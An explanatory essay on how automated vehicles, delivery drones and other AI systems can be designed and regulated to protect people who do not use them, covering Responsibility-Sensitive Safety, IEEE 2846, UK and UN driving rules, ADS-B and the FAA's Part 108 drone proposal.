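# Designing AI systems to stay safe alongside people who refuse to adopt them

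## Who does not adopt, and why that matters for safety

Automated systems work among people who do not use them. Driverless taxis share streets with cyclists and ordinary cars, delivery drones cross airspace where private pilots fly, and hospitals run diagnostic software on wards where some patients object to it. A non-adopter is anyone affected by such a system who does not use it, whatever the reason. Engineers and regulators have to decide how much of non-adopters' behaviour a system must handle, how to protect them when it fails, and whether the law may eventually require them to adopt it.

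What counts as adoption varies with the setting. On the road, a person adopts by riding in an automated vehicle instead of driving. Engineers use the term mixed traffic for roads where automated vehicles travel among human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. In health care, adoption means accepting AI in one's treatment or letting a hospital share one's records with AI developers. With infrastructure, it means replacing old equipment, such as giving up a copper telephone line before the company switches it off. A driver can choose again for each journey, but a patient may never be told there is a choice, and a householder with a copper line becomes a non-adopter by doing nothing while the network changes. People also move in and out of the category, as when a robotaxi passenger gets out and becomes a pedestrian.

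The adoption share is the fraction of people, vehicles or devices in a setting that use the new system, and it can vary greatly with the setting chosen. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The United States has more than 280 million registered vehicles, so even the larger fleet would be fewer than one in 10,000. But the taxis run in only some cities, and their share of the vehicles on a busy street in one of those cities can be many times higher.

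Chatbots are a better-measured case, though they pose less physical danger. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About 51% said they never use a chatbot, ranging from 34% of adults under 30 to 77% of those 65 and older. Two-thirds of the non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

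Attitudes to automated cars are harder to read. In an early 2025 survey by AAA, the US motoring association, six in ten Americans said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, though the share who would trust one had risen from 9% to 13% in a year. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with robotaxis and privately owned automated cars fell over that period. Neither survey measures what people do when a cheap automated ride is available, but neither gives designers much reason to plan for roads without human drivers.

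### Four kinds of non-adopter

Researchers in human–computer interaction have tended to treat non-users of a technology as future users. Satchell and Dourish (2009), in *Beyond The User*, objected to this and described six forms of non-use: lagging adoption, active resistance, disenchantment, disenfranchisement, displacement (benefiting through someone else's use, as when a villager's neighbour relays telephone messages) and disinterest. Safety work can use four broader groups, made up of people who refuse the system, cannot use it, do not know about it, or actively oppose it.

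A refuser could use the system and has decided not to. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) imagine a patient with a complex condition who asks her physician not to use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in her care. People who could use the system but are merely uninterested don't fit this label well, because they have hardly refused anything. Lack of interest is the reason Pew's non-users gave most often.

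Other people would adopt if they could. A home carer who drives a fifteen-year-old hatchback between clients might like a car that brakes by itself, but she cannot afford one. Satchell and Dourish also list disability, geography and missing infrastructure as barriers.

Another non-adopter is a dinner guest whose host's smart speaker picks up his conversation. He does not know that the device is listening, so he never considers whether to adopt or refuse it. In its more familiar sense, *not knowing* means not knowing how to use the device.

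Finally, a resident who puts a traffic cone on the bonnet of a robotaxi to stop it moving is an active opponent. She is also a refuser, but unlike an ordinary refuser, she interferes with the system instead of leaving it alone. She may object to something other than the machine itself. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke looms in the nineteenth century. Satchell and Dourish, following the historian E. P. Thompson, argue that they were fighting the social changes that came with industrial capitalism, which the looms symbolised and helped bring about. Similarly, better sensors will not win over a resident who objects to a company running experiments on her street.

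These four people need different things, so a designer who treats them alike will make mistakes. A lower price helps the carer but not the patient, who needs a way to get the service without the automated version. The guest needs a notice and an off switch. The resident calls for protection against interference and probably a political hearing.

In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) report that among 373 Italian-speaking adults who did not use AI chatbots, 40.5% were unaware of them or unable to use them, and 59.5% stayed away by preference or because they saw no use in them. When asked what might lead them to start, 70.2% of those who lacked the knowledge or skill wanted help with understanding and using the tools. Deliberate non-users were much more likely to have no interest in ever starting (31.9% against 12.6%). Both groups wanted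 guarantees of privacy and reliability, so providing these would serve both. The respondents were volunteers, recruited mostly online and through the press, so the contrast between the groups is more trustworthy than their exact sizes, which probably do not carry over to Italy as a whole.

Perhaps the most tempting mistake is to treat every non-adopter as a late adopter. Satchell and Dourish point out that the standard account of how technologies spread treats non-use as temporary and people who never adopt as too few to matter. That assumption is dangerous for a safety engineer because it seems to justify protections that last only until the remaining people adopt. The opposite mistake is to assume that non-adopters are hostile, and so to treat a confused pedestrian as a saboteur. A hospital that attributes every refusal to ignorance will hand a leaflet to a patient who has a considered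 objection.

People's reasons for not adopting an AI system matter mainly for what the operator does beforehand, in pricing, notices and alternatives. A self-driving car approaching a crossing cannot tell why a pedestrian is on foot, and it has to brake whatever the reason. The exception is opposition, which also matters at the crossing because someone who wants the car to stop may step out on purpose.

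### How non-adopters make the task harder

Non-adopters complicate an automated system's task because they act in ways its designers did not expect, send it no signal, and are absent from its data.

People cross in the middle of the block, wave a car through when it has no right of way, and cycle on the wrong side of the road. Human drivers handle most of this without much thought, but an automated system can handle only what its designers prepared it for, directly or through training. Designers have overlooked very ordinary behavior. Fortune (2019) reported from investigators' documents that the design of an Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 made no allowance for jaywalkers. Human drivers can also misjudge automated cars. For example, a driver who expects the car ahead to roll forward, as a human-driven car would, may run into an automated one that keeps waiting.

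The lack of a signal is a separate difficulty. Automated systems can find one another by radio, but cyclists and some light aircraft carry no transmitter. Engineers call anything that does not broadcast the expected signal non-cooperative, a word that implies no hostility. Arguments about when a drone must give way to a crewed aircraft therefore depend partly on who is broadcasting. Without a signal, the system has to rely on its own cameras, radar and similar sensors, which can be weakest where people most need them. AAA's tests of automatic braking for pedestrians found that the systems were improving but still struggled in the dark, when pedestrians are most likely to die, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025). In some cases high-visibility clothing, which was designed for human eyes, made detection less likely,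 so pedestrians who wore it for safety could be in more danger.

People who avoid a system leave little data in it. Savoldi and colleagues note that large studies of chatbot use rely on conversation logs, which contain only users. Their own survey tried to include non-users as well, but its sample was unrepresentative: about 69% of respondents were graduates, compared with roughly 15% of the Italian population. In medicine, Temsah and colleagues observe that patients from groups with little representation in a model's development data may have good reason to refuse it. If refusal also keeps their records out of the next round of training, the next model will have even less data about them.

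The difficulties compound, and solving one does not solve the others. Even if a perfect sensor detected a person on an unlit road, the software would still have to predict where he would walk.

### Harm to people who never agreed

AI systems also harm people who do not adopt them. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) by who was harmed. Most of the incidents hurt people or groups who had not interacted with the system, such as someone unaware that their image had been faked. The benefits went mainly to users and makers. Li and colleagues call this a breakdown of accountability, because people who choose a technology for its benefits ordinarily bear its risks too.

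Malicious use was the most frequent failure, with 198 occurrences. False statements by the software occurred 56 times and mostly hurt the people using it. A more accurate model would therefore do little to protect bystanders, and might be more useful to fraudsters.

The pattern is uncertain because incident databases over-represent sensational cases, especially deepfakes, and the researchers coded the worst case when the outcome was unclear. An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incident reports, covering all kinds of AI, found the opposite pattern, with most incidents harming the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. That is plausible, but some of the difference could arise because Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues classified them by hand.

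Bystanders can lose out even when nobody means them harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an AI assistant helping one person in a simple grid world shared with a bystander. The help reduced the bystander's power to act in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities. These percentages mean little outside the simulation, but the mechanism is easy to recognise in a delivery robot that blocks a wheelchair by waiting on a narrow pavement while serving its customer.

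Consent offers non-adopters little protection because they seldom get the chance to give or withhold it. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) describes bystanders whose data a device collects passively and who rarely have any setting to adjust. Some manufacturers acknowledge these bystanders, but mostly in a disclaimer that makes the device's owner responsible. On roads, the European Commission's report on the ethics of automated vehicles, as quoted in *Elements Of Legislation For Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), states that vehicles should adapt to vulnerable road users, rather than those users having to adapt to new dangers.

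### Individual benefit, network benefit and the two policy questions

Some safety equipment has an individual benefit, meaning that it makes the adopter or others nearby safer even if nobody else adopts it. With automatic emergency braking, the car's own sensors detect an obstacle and the car brakes if the driver does not, so the car in front needs no equipment. The system cuts rear-end crashes in half, according to a study by carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* puts the reduction at 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023. People outside cars gain less. Vehicles with the pedestrian version had 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and people using scooters or wheelchairs.

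A network benefit appears only when many or all others adopt too. Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio lets cars broadcast their speed, heading and braking to one another. The signals pass around corners and through bad weather, where cameras can fail (US Federal Register, 2023). But a car without the radio sends nothing. In a notice that opened the way to making V2V compulsory in new cars, the US agency NHTSA accepted that early adopters would gain no immediate safety benefit (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, 2014).

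The radio can help only when both cars in an encounter have it. If a fraction *p* of cars have the radio and cars meet at random, the probability of that is *p*². The radio can therefore help in 1% of encounters when a tenth of cars have it, 25% when half do, and 81% when nine-tenths do. Automatic braking needs only the following car to have it, so its protection against rear-end crashes grows in proportion to *p*.

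The remaining policy questions are whether safety requires universal adoption and whether the state may impose it through a mandate, meaning a legal duty to adopt or a ban on the alternative.

Showing that a safety technology needs wide adoption does not settle whether to make it compulsory, as vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio illustrates. NHTSA believed that without a mandate a critical mass of equipped cars would take many years to develop, "if ever", and it estimated that two applications of the radio would prevent over a thousand deaths a year. Yet it conceded in a 2014 notice that it had no authority to make drivers retrofit the cars they already owned. In 2023 the agency withdrew its proposed mandate because newer radio technology had appeared and the rules on frequencies had changed, though it still described V2V as highly promising for safety.

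Even a government with the legal power would have to decide who pays, which matters to the carer with the old hatchback. It would also face objections that it could not answer with crash estimates. Most of the private citizens who commented on the V2V proposal raised cybersecurity, privacy or sensitivity to electromagnetic fields.

Even if a system doesn't need everyone to adopt it, a government might still make adoption compulsory. If automated cars cope perfectly well with a minority of human drivers, for example, a legislature might still ban manual driving to prevent the deaths it causes. Governments require seat belts for a similar reason, even though traffic would still flow if a few people didn't wear them.

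## Deciding which human behaviour to plan for

Designers of automated cars have to decide which actions by human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians to plan for, because no car can be safe against everything those people might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, gives the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. If one of those vehicles swerves into it, the car has nowhere to go. This situation arises on every highway with more than two lanes, so according to the paper, a car could rule it out only by staying in the parking lot.

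Designers have to assume that people won't do certain things. Engineers use the term "reasonably foreseeable behaviour" for the actions a system must handle. Human drivers also make assumptions about other people, such as when someone drives through a green light at full speed and counts on the cross traffic to stop. Designers make these assumptions even when they don't write them down, as with the Uber test car, whose design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Writing the assumptions down lets a regulator dispute them.

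A company that judges safety by counting crashes, rather than by examining its assumptions about human behaviour, discovers a bad assumption only after somebody has been hurt. Fatal accidents are also too rare to give quick results. Human drivers have roughly one per million hours, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Injuries are more common, so counting them gives results sooner. The UK government's consultation paper on safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), cites Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles.

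### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is a mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. In words, it has five rules:

- Don't run into the vehicle in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something that others give you, even when the light is green.
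- Take care where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

The rule about the vehicle in front becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the designer considers foreseeable. In the worst case, the rear car goes on accelerating until its system responds, and then brakes only moderately. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

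`d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)`

where

- `d` is the gap between the two cars, in metres;
- `v_r` and `v_f` are the speeds of the rear and front cars, in metres per second;
- `t` is the rear car's response time, in seconds;
- `a` is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time, in m/s²;
- `b_min` is the least braking that the rear car must then apply, in m/s²;
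- `b_max` is the hardest braking that the designer assumes of the front car, in m/s².

The terms before the minus sign add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance. A negative result means no gap is needed.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake, by which time it is doing 21 m/s, and another 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the rear car needs a gap of about 40 metres, or two seconds' travel.

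When the gap falls below `d`, the rear car must respond. It may accelerate at no more than `a` during the response time, and then it must brake at `b_min` or harder until the gap is safe again. The gap has to fall below `d` before a collision can happen, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to stop, so a car that always responds this way never hits the one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this result for movement along the lane with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. The proof assumes working sensors, so it doesn't cover a car that fails to detect what is ahead.

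RSS protects the driver in front whether or not she adopts it. The car behind won't hit her unless she reverses or brakes harder than `b_max`. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules, but mixed traffic will not meet that condition.

### Choosing the numbers

The rear car cannot measure how hard the car ahead can brake, so the designer has to choose a value for `b_max`. Assuming 6 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² reduces the required gap from about 40 metres to about 32. But if a dog runs into the road and the driver in front brakes at 8 m/s², she stops in 25 metres instead of the 33 the designer allowed for, and a rear car that brakes at only 4 m/s² hits her at about 29 km/h. At the other extreme, the designer could treat every car ahead as stationary. This would require a gap of 65 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues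 reject because traffic could not flow normally.

Other drivers are also more likely to cut in when the gap is longer. A driver who moves into the middle of a 40-metre gap leaves about 18 metres behind her, so the automated car has to drop back. This slows the traffic behind and opens a new gap for the next driver. RSS assigns responsibility to the driver who cut in, but that doesn't restore the lost distance. Some people may cut in deliberately because they expect the car to yield. One respondent to the UK government's call for evidence warned that people might drive more aggressively around automated cars that seemed too cautious.

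A machine's faster reactions don't automatically make other people safer. In the same example, the formula would give a gap of 73 metres for a response time of 1.5 seconds, against 40 metres for half a second. If a company uses the quicker reactions to follow more closely, the driver in front gains little from them.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. That seems right, because a company's passengers enjoy the quicker journey while people outside the car share the risk. No single set of numbers is likely to be correct for every country. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS draws a line between assertive and aggressive driving, and that where the line falls depends on what a particular society accepts.

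### IEEE 2846 and reasonably foreseeable assumptions

The IEEE, a professional body that publishes engineering standards, set up a working group on the same problem, led by Jack Weast of Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), the group aimed to balance safety against what companies could feasibly apply, without trying to eliminate every hazard. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846-2022, lists reasonably foreseeable assumptions about how other road users move. A car's safety model must take at least these into account.

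*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the standard contains no procedure for checking compliance and no required behaviour for the automated car itself. It also does not guarantee that two compliant cars will be safe around each other. For example, one company might assume that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s² while another sells a car that brakes at 8 m/s².

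Another limitation is that IEEE 2846 deals with what other people may reasonably do, but not with what they may reasonably expect from the automated car, as *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) observes. Designs for non-adopters need to account for both. For example, a driver may expect the automated car ahead to roll forward when it instead keeps waiting.

Researchers can take the numbers from recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) followed the standard to produce limits on road users' movements in four scenarios, based on how often the behaviour occurred. It left intersections, roundabouts and hidden road users to future work, although these are among the hardest cases for pedestrians and cyclists. Such data are better than guesswork, but someone still has to decide how rare an action must be before designers may ignore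 it. If a limit covers all but one in 100,000 braking events, a fleet that meets a million such events a day will meet ten that fall outside the limit.

### The careful and competent driver

Lawmakers have mostly avoided such limits and instead compared the machine with a good human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). It requires ministers to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make the roads safer overall. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the law already uses this benchmark to assess human driving. The benchmark is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking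 at their phones.

The Law Commissions, which review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, also gave ministers the options of making automated cars as safe as a human driver who does not cause a "fault accident", or safer overall than the average driver. The fault standard is the closest to RSS. The problem with the overall standard is that a fleet could meet it by protecting its passengers extremely well while hitting more cyclists.

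The government published ten draft principles in June 2026, and the consultation closed that September. Under one principle, automated cars should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to a particular group of road users, which addresses the cyclist problem. Under another, they should behave in a way that other people understand, which covers some of what IEEE 2846 omits. The draft contains no numerical target. The government argues that Britain has too few automated cars to produce statistically meaningful results, and that collision figures would arrive too late to decide whether a car should be allowed on the road. Omitting a target is reasonable for now, but it means examiners must rely heavily on their own judgement. British agencies have already adapted the framework for human driving tests to assess automated vehicles.

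The United Nations has adopted a similar benchmark. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the UN forum for vehicle regulation approved rules in June 2026 that require automated driving to match or exceed that of a competent human driver. An earlier UN rule, on automated lane keeping, was much narrower. It largely avoided the question of pedestrians by confining the system to roads where walking and cycling are prohibited, according to a summary reproduced by MarkLines.

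GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the two texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Countries that take part in the technical regulation, including the United States, decide how much of it to put into national law. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a separate agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the regulation on 30 July, starting a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect around the end of January 2027.

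According to the draft technical regulation quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable the system must aim to make it less severe. The draft has no numerical thresholds for either duty. Instead, the manufacturer submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. In a meeting report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

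Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objected that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if nobody independent examined them. The following-distance example suggests this is a serious problem, because there is no official value of `b_max` for a careful human driver. A manufacturer could choose an optimistic value and describe the result as careful driving, and probably only an outside reviewer would challenge it.

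The UN rules also discourage too much caution by forbidding unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April 2026 the UK proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), to clarify that a car may join from a slip road or wait to make a turn even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. This protects non-adopters, because penalising companies for every delay would encourage them to make their cars pull into shorter gaps in traffic. Delegates were still discussing revisions to the wider guidance document in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

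### Being blameless and being safe

A rule can assign blame correctly and still permit injuries that the car could have prevented. I think this is the central worry about RSS, and one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples gives it some support.

A car follows another at a proper distance on a highway. The driver in front swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary car, and the following car can't stop in time and hits it, injuring the person inside. Under RSS, the following car is not responsible, because it may assume that the driver ahead was keeping her own distance. She wasn't involved in the crash, so it isn't clear that she is to blame either.

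Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption by calculating that a car at 30 m/s needs 45 metres to brake to a stop, which is more than drivers commonly leave. But a car at that speed covers 45 metres in only 1.5 seconds. Adding half a second for the driver to respond brings the distance to 60 metres, the two-second gap that Britain's Highway Code recommends. A careful and competent driver might therefore avoid a crash for which RSS would hold nobody responsible.

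The best reply to the objection is the rule that a car must avoid any crash it can. In the earlier example, a car followed at 32 metres because its designer assumed the driver in front would brake at no more than 6 m/s². She braked at 8, and the car behind braked at only 4 and hit her. RSS requires the rear car to brake harder if that would prevent the collision without causing another, and at 6 m/s² it would stop about 10 metres short of her. Similarly, a green light does not entitle a car to drive into someone stuck in the junction.

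This answers the objection when the car can avoid the collision. The answer is weaker when it can't, because RSS defines an evasive manoeuvre as one that prevents the collision altogether and has no separate duty to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The UN requirement to reduce severity adds that duty. Neither rule can undo a decision the car made several seconds earlier, such as how fast to approach.

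### People who act outside the assumptions

Speed matters most when a child runs out from behind a parked car. RSS lets designers assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly enter the road, because otherwise cars would have to drive very slowly past every parked vehicle. The assumptions depend on the street. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must be ready to yield, but on some roads with pavements a car may travel at normal speed without expecting anyone to step out.

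Suppose the child appears 12 metres ahead, and the car responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². At 30 km/h it stops after 8.5 metres. At 50 km/h it needs 19 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 38 km/h. The faster car may be blameless under RSS if she was outside the model's assumptions, but only the slower car avoids hitting her. Better predictions of her movements would not have helped before she came into view.

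A child who breaks the rules is still entitled to protection. The operator owes it to her to make the car drive more slowly where children are likely to be, even if the law permits a higher speed. Once she is visible, the car should brake immediately, whoever has priority, and swerve only if it can do so without hitting someone else. If it can't avoid hitting her, it should slow down as much as possible before impact.

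The operator also owes her an honest account of what happened. The UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2021) describes an unoccupied self-driving car hitting a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. It asks what data the public would expect the car to have recorded. The new UN rules require automated vehicles to store safety-relevant data, and manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles' performance. In Molly's case, those records could show how fast the car was going, when it detected her and when it braked. They could also show that the designers' assumptions were wrong. If children keep running out on a particular street, their behaviour there is foreseeable, and the company should lower the car's speed.

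## Detecting people who send no signal

Even if a car slows down on a street where children play, it still has to detect a child who carries no transmitter. Regulators can protect people who send no signal by requiring everyone to broadcast their position, or by requiring machines to detect those who don't. On the road, the car is mostly responsible for detection. US regulators are still arguing about who should be responsible in the air, because delivery drones have begun to share low airspace with gliders, crop-dusters and helicopters, many of which don't broadcast their position.

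A broadcast is easy to receive and works in cloud and darkness, but it protects only people whose equipment is switched on and working. A sensor on the machine can protect anyone in range, including people who have never heard of the system, but it adds weight and cost, and it makes mistakes.

### ADS-B Out and its gaps

ADS-B Out (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) is equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's GPS position, altitude and speed. It transmits at least once a second, while radar updates every 5 to 12 seconds, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the office that audits US federal agencies for Congress. Anyone in range with a receiver, called ADS-B In, can pick up the signal.

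Since January 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required ADS-B Out in the busier parts of US airspace. These include Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports, Class C airspace, which surrounds other airports with a control tower and radar service, and most airspace above 10,000 feet.

The largest gap is near the ground. Away from those airports, a crop-duster or a helicopter can legally fly all day without broadcasting. Balloons, gliders and other aircraft built without an engine-driven electrical system are exempt even in some of the airspace where the rule applies. Aircraft on sensitive government missions may switch the equipment off, and a defence law prohibits the FAA from requiring it on some military aircraft, such as fighters and bombers. Some pilots also refuse to broadcast. One pilots' group told GAO that pilots worry that the FAA or the police will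 use the broadcasts to catch breaches of noise rules.

The military gap contributed to the collision of an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a training flight and was not broadcasting because of security concerns, according to an Associated Press story in Little Apple Post, *Moran celebrates safety reform deal to prevent another DC midair collision* (2026). Investigators found that its ADS-B Out would not have worked even if the crew had turned it on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, identified many other causes, including warning signs that the FAA had missed for years. But its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the pilots would have avoided the collision if both aircraft had carried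 ADS-B In.

In response, the Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed its own version, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. Negotiators announced a combined bill on 7 December 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Aircraft that must already have ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031. The military could no longer use its exemption for routine flights, proficiency flights or transporting officials from other agencies, but could still use it for special missions. Larger passenger aircraft would need a receiver built into the cockpit equipment, and some operators could ask for up to two more years to install it, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). As of 8 December, Congress had not yet passed the bill.

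The ROTOR Act would require ADS-B In only on aircraft already subject to the ADS-B Out rule, although the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) describes the requirement as covering all aircraft. A glider pilot or crop-duster outside that rule would still not have to broadcast. The new receivers also would not show pilots the small drones around them, because the FAA generally forbids those drones to transmit ADS-B Out. It fears that large numbers of them would saturate the frequencies and interfere with signals from crewed aircraft.

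### How drones find silent aircraft

"Detect and avoid" means a system's ability to find other traffic with its own sensors and keep clear of it. A drone must detect an aircraft at a distance equal to their closing speed multiplied by the warning time. Suppose a light aeroplane at 50 m/s and a delivery drone at 20 m/s are flying straight towards each other. They close at 70 m/s, so thirty seconds' warning requires a detection range of 2.1 km. If the drone is hovering, 1.5 km is enough.

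A drone that carries ADS-B In, or whose operator has a receiver on the ground, can usually detect another aircraft that is broadcasting. One operator told GAO that its drones detect such aircraft a few miles away. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, and most of them relied on ADS-B In. But hills block the signal, and jamming or faking GPS can remove or falsify the position in the broadcast. Officials at the Department of Transportation told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft.

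To find an aircraft that broadcasts nothing, the drone needs another kind of sensor, and each kind fails in its own way:

- **Cameras** can look in every direction at once, from the drone or from a tripod on the ground. They have trouble telling aircraft from birds, and clouds can hide an aircraft from them.
- **Microphones** pick up engines and propellers, whose sounds differ enough for software to recognise types of aircraft. They work best in quiet, remote places, because wind and road traffic can mask the sound.
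- **Ground radar** works day and night. But its range can be short and operators cannot easily move it, so the drone has to stay in one area.

Sound also arrives late. The noise of an aeroplane 2.1 km away takes about six seconds to reach the drone, and in that time the distance between them shrinks by roughly 400 metres. A microphone that could hear that far would therefore give about 24 seconds' warning instead of 30.

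Cameras have difficulty telling aircraft from birds at a distance, so the operator has to compromise on when the drone reacts. If the software reacts to every speck, the drone will spend much of its flight avoiding birds, but if it waits until it can make out wings and a tail, it may have lost most of the thirty seconds.

Pilots' groups told GAO that drones would be safest with both an ADS-B In receiver and a second sensor. If a tenth of aircraft send no signal, a drone with only a receiver misses 10% of aircraft. Adding a camera that detects four out of five of the silent ones reduces that to 2%. This calculation assumes that the receiver and the camera fail independently, which is too optimistic where a ridge blocks both the radio signal and the view. The second sensor also helps if a pilot's transmitter breaks.

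Extra sensors make a drone heavier and therefore more dangerous in a collision, as one drone company objected, but the added weight matters only in the collisions that still happen. If a sensor prevents half of all collisions, the added weight would have to make each remaining one twice as harmful to cancel the benefit.

### The Part 108 proposal

Under current US rules, a small drone must give way to every other aircraft, and its operator must keep it in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, to allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight. According to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025), they would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) and flying up to 400 feet above the ground.

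The proposal would reverse the right of way for many aircraft that do not broadcast. As FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains, a Part 108 drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless that aircraft was

- broadcasting its position with ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
- in Class B or C airspace;
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport; or
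- over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

The approved alternative would be some form of electronic conspicuity, meaning any device that makes an aircraft electronically visible to others. Drones would have to be able to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. In "shielded areas", such as the space near power lines, drones would have priority even over aircraft that were broadcasting.

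A hot-air balloon without a transmitter flying over farmland would therefore have to give way to a delivery drone, although a balloonist can do little except climb or descend.

The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed flights below 500 feet but decided against proposing it because of the cost and burden to pilots. The right-of-way rule was a milder way to get more pilots to broadcast, since those who wanted to keep priority could buy a device. GAO reports that the FAA planned to define a cheap, portable device that would work in any aircraft, even one without an electrical system.

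The idea of giving drones priority over silent aircraft came from a 2022 recommendation by an FAA advisory committee. The FAA told GAO that the committee had not accounted for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or of police and military aircraft flying with it turned off, and that these aircraft's ability to give way was a problem. The same criticism applies to much of the FAA's own proposal, because its exceptions protect silent aircraft near airports and over dense cities but not a crop-duster over a field or a police helicopter over a small town.

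### What pilots and drone companies want

The FAA received about 3,100 comments, and more than half of them discussed right of way. Many said the rules would be confusing if a pilot's priority changed as he flew between areas. Others objected that crewed aircraft could not realistically give way to drones.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which has 300,000 members, argued that right of way should still depend on how well an aircraft can manoeuvre, as it has for decades. Many drones can stop in mid-air or turn abruptly, which most aeroplanes can't do. The association supports cheap broadcasting devices but opposes making them a condition of right of way (AOPA, 2025). It wants Part 108 drones to be able to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, wherever they fly.

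Other pilots were more willing to accept broadcasting. The business-aviation association NBAA called for electronic conspicuity for all airspace users, although its members disliked the presumption in favour of drones. Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch* reports that paraglider, balloon and ultralight pilots said they often could not carry the equipment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that pilots also objected to the ban on drones transmitting ADS-B Out.

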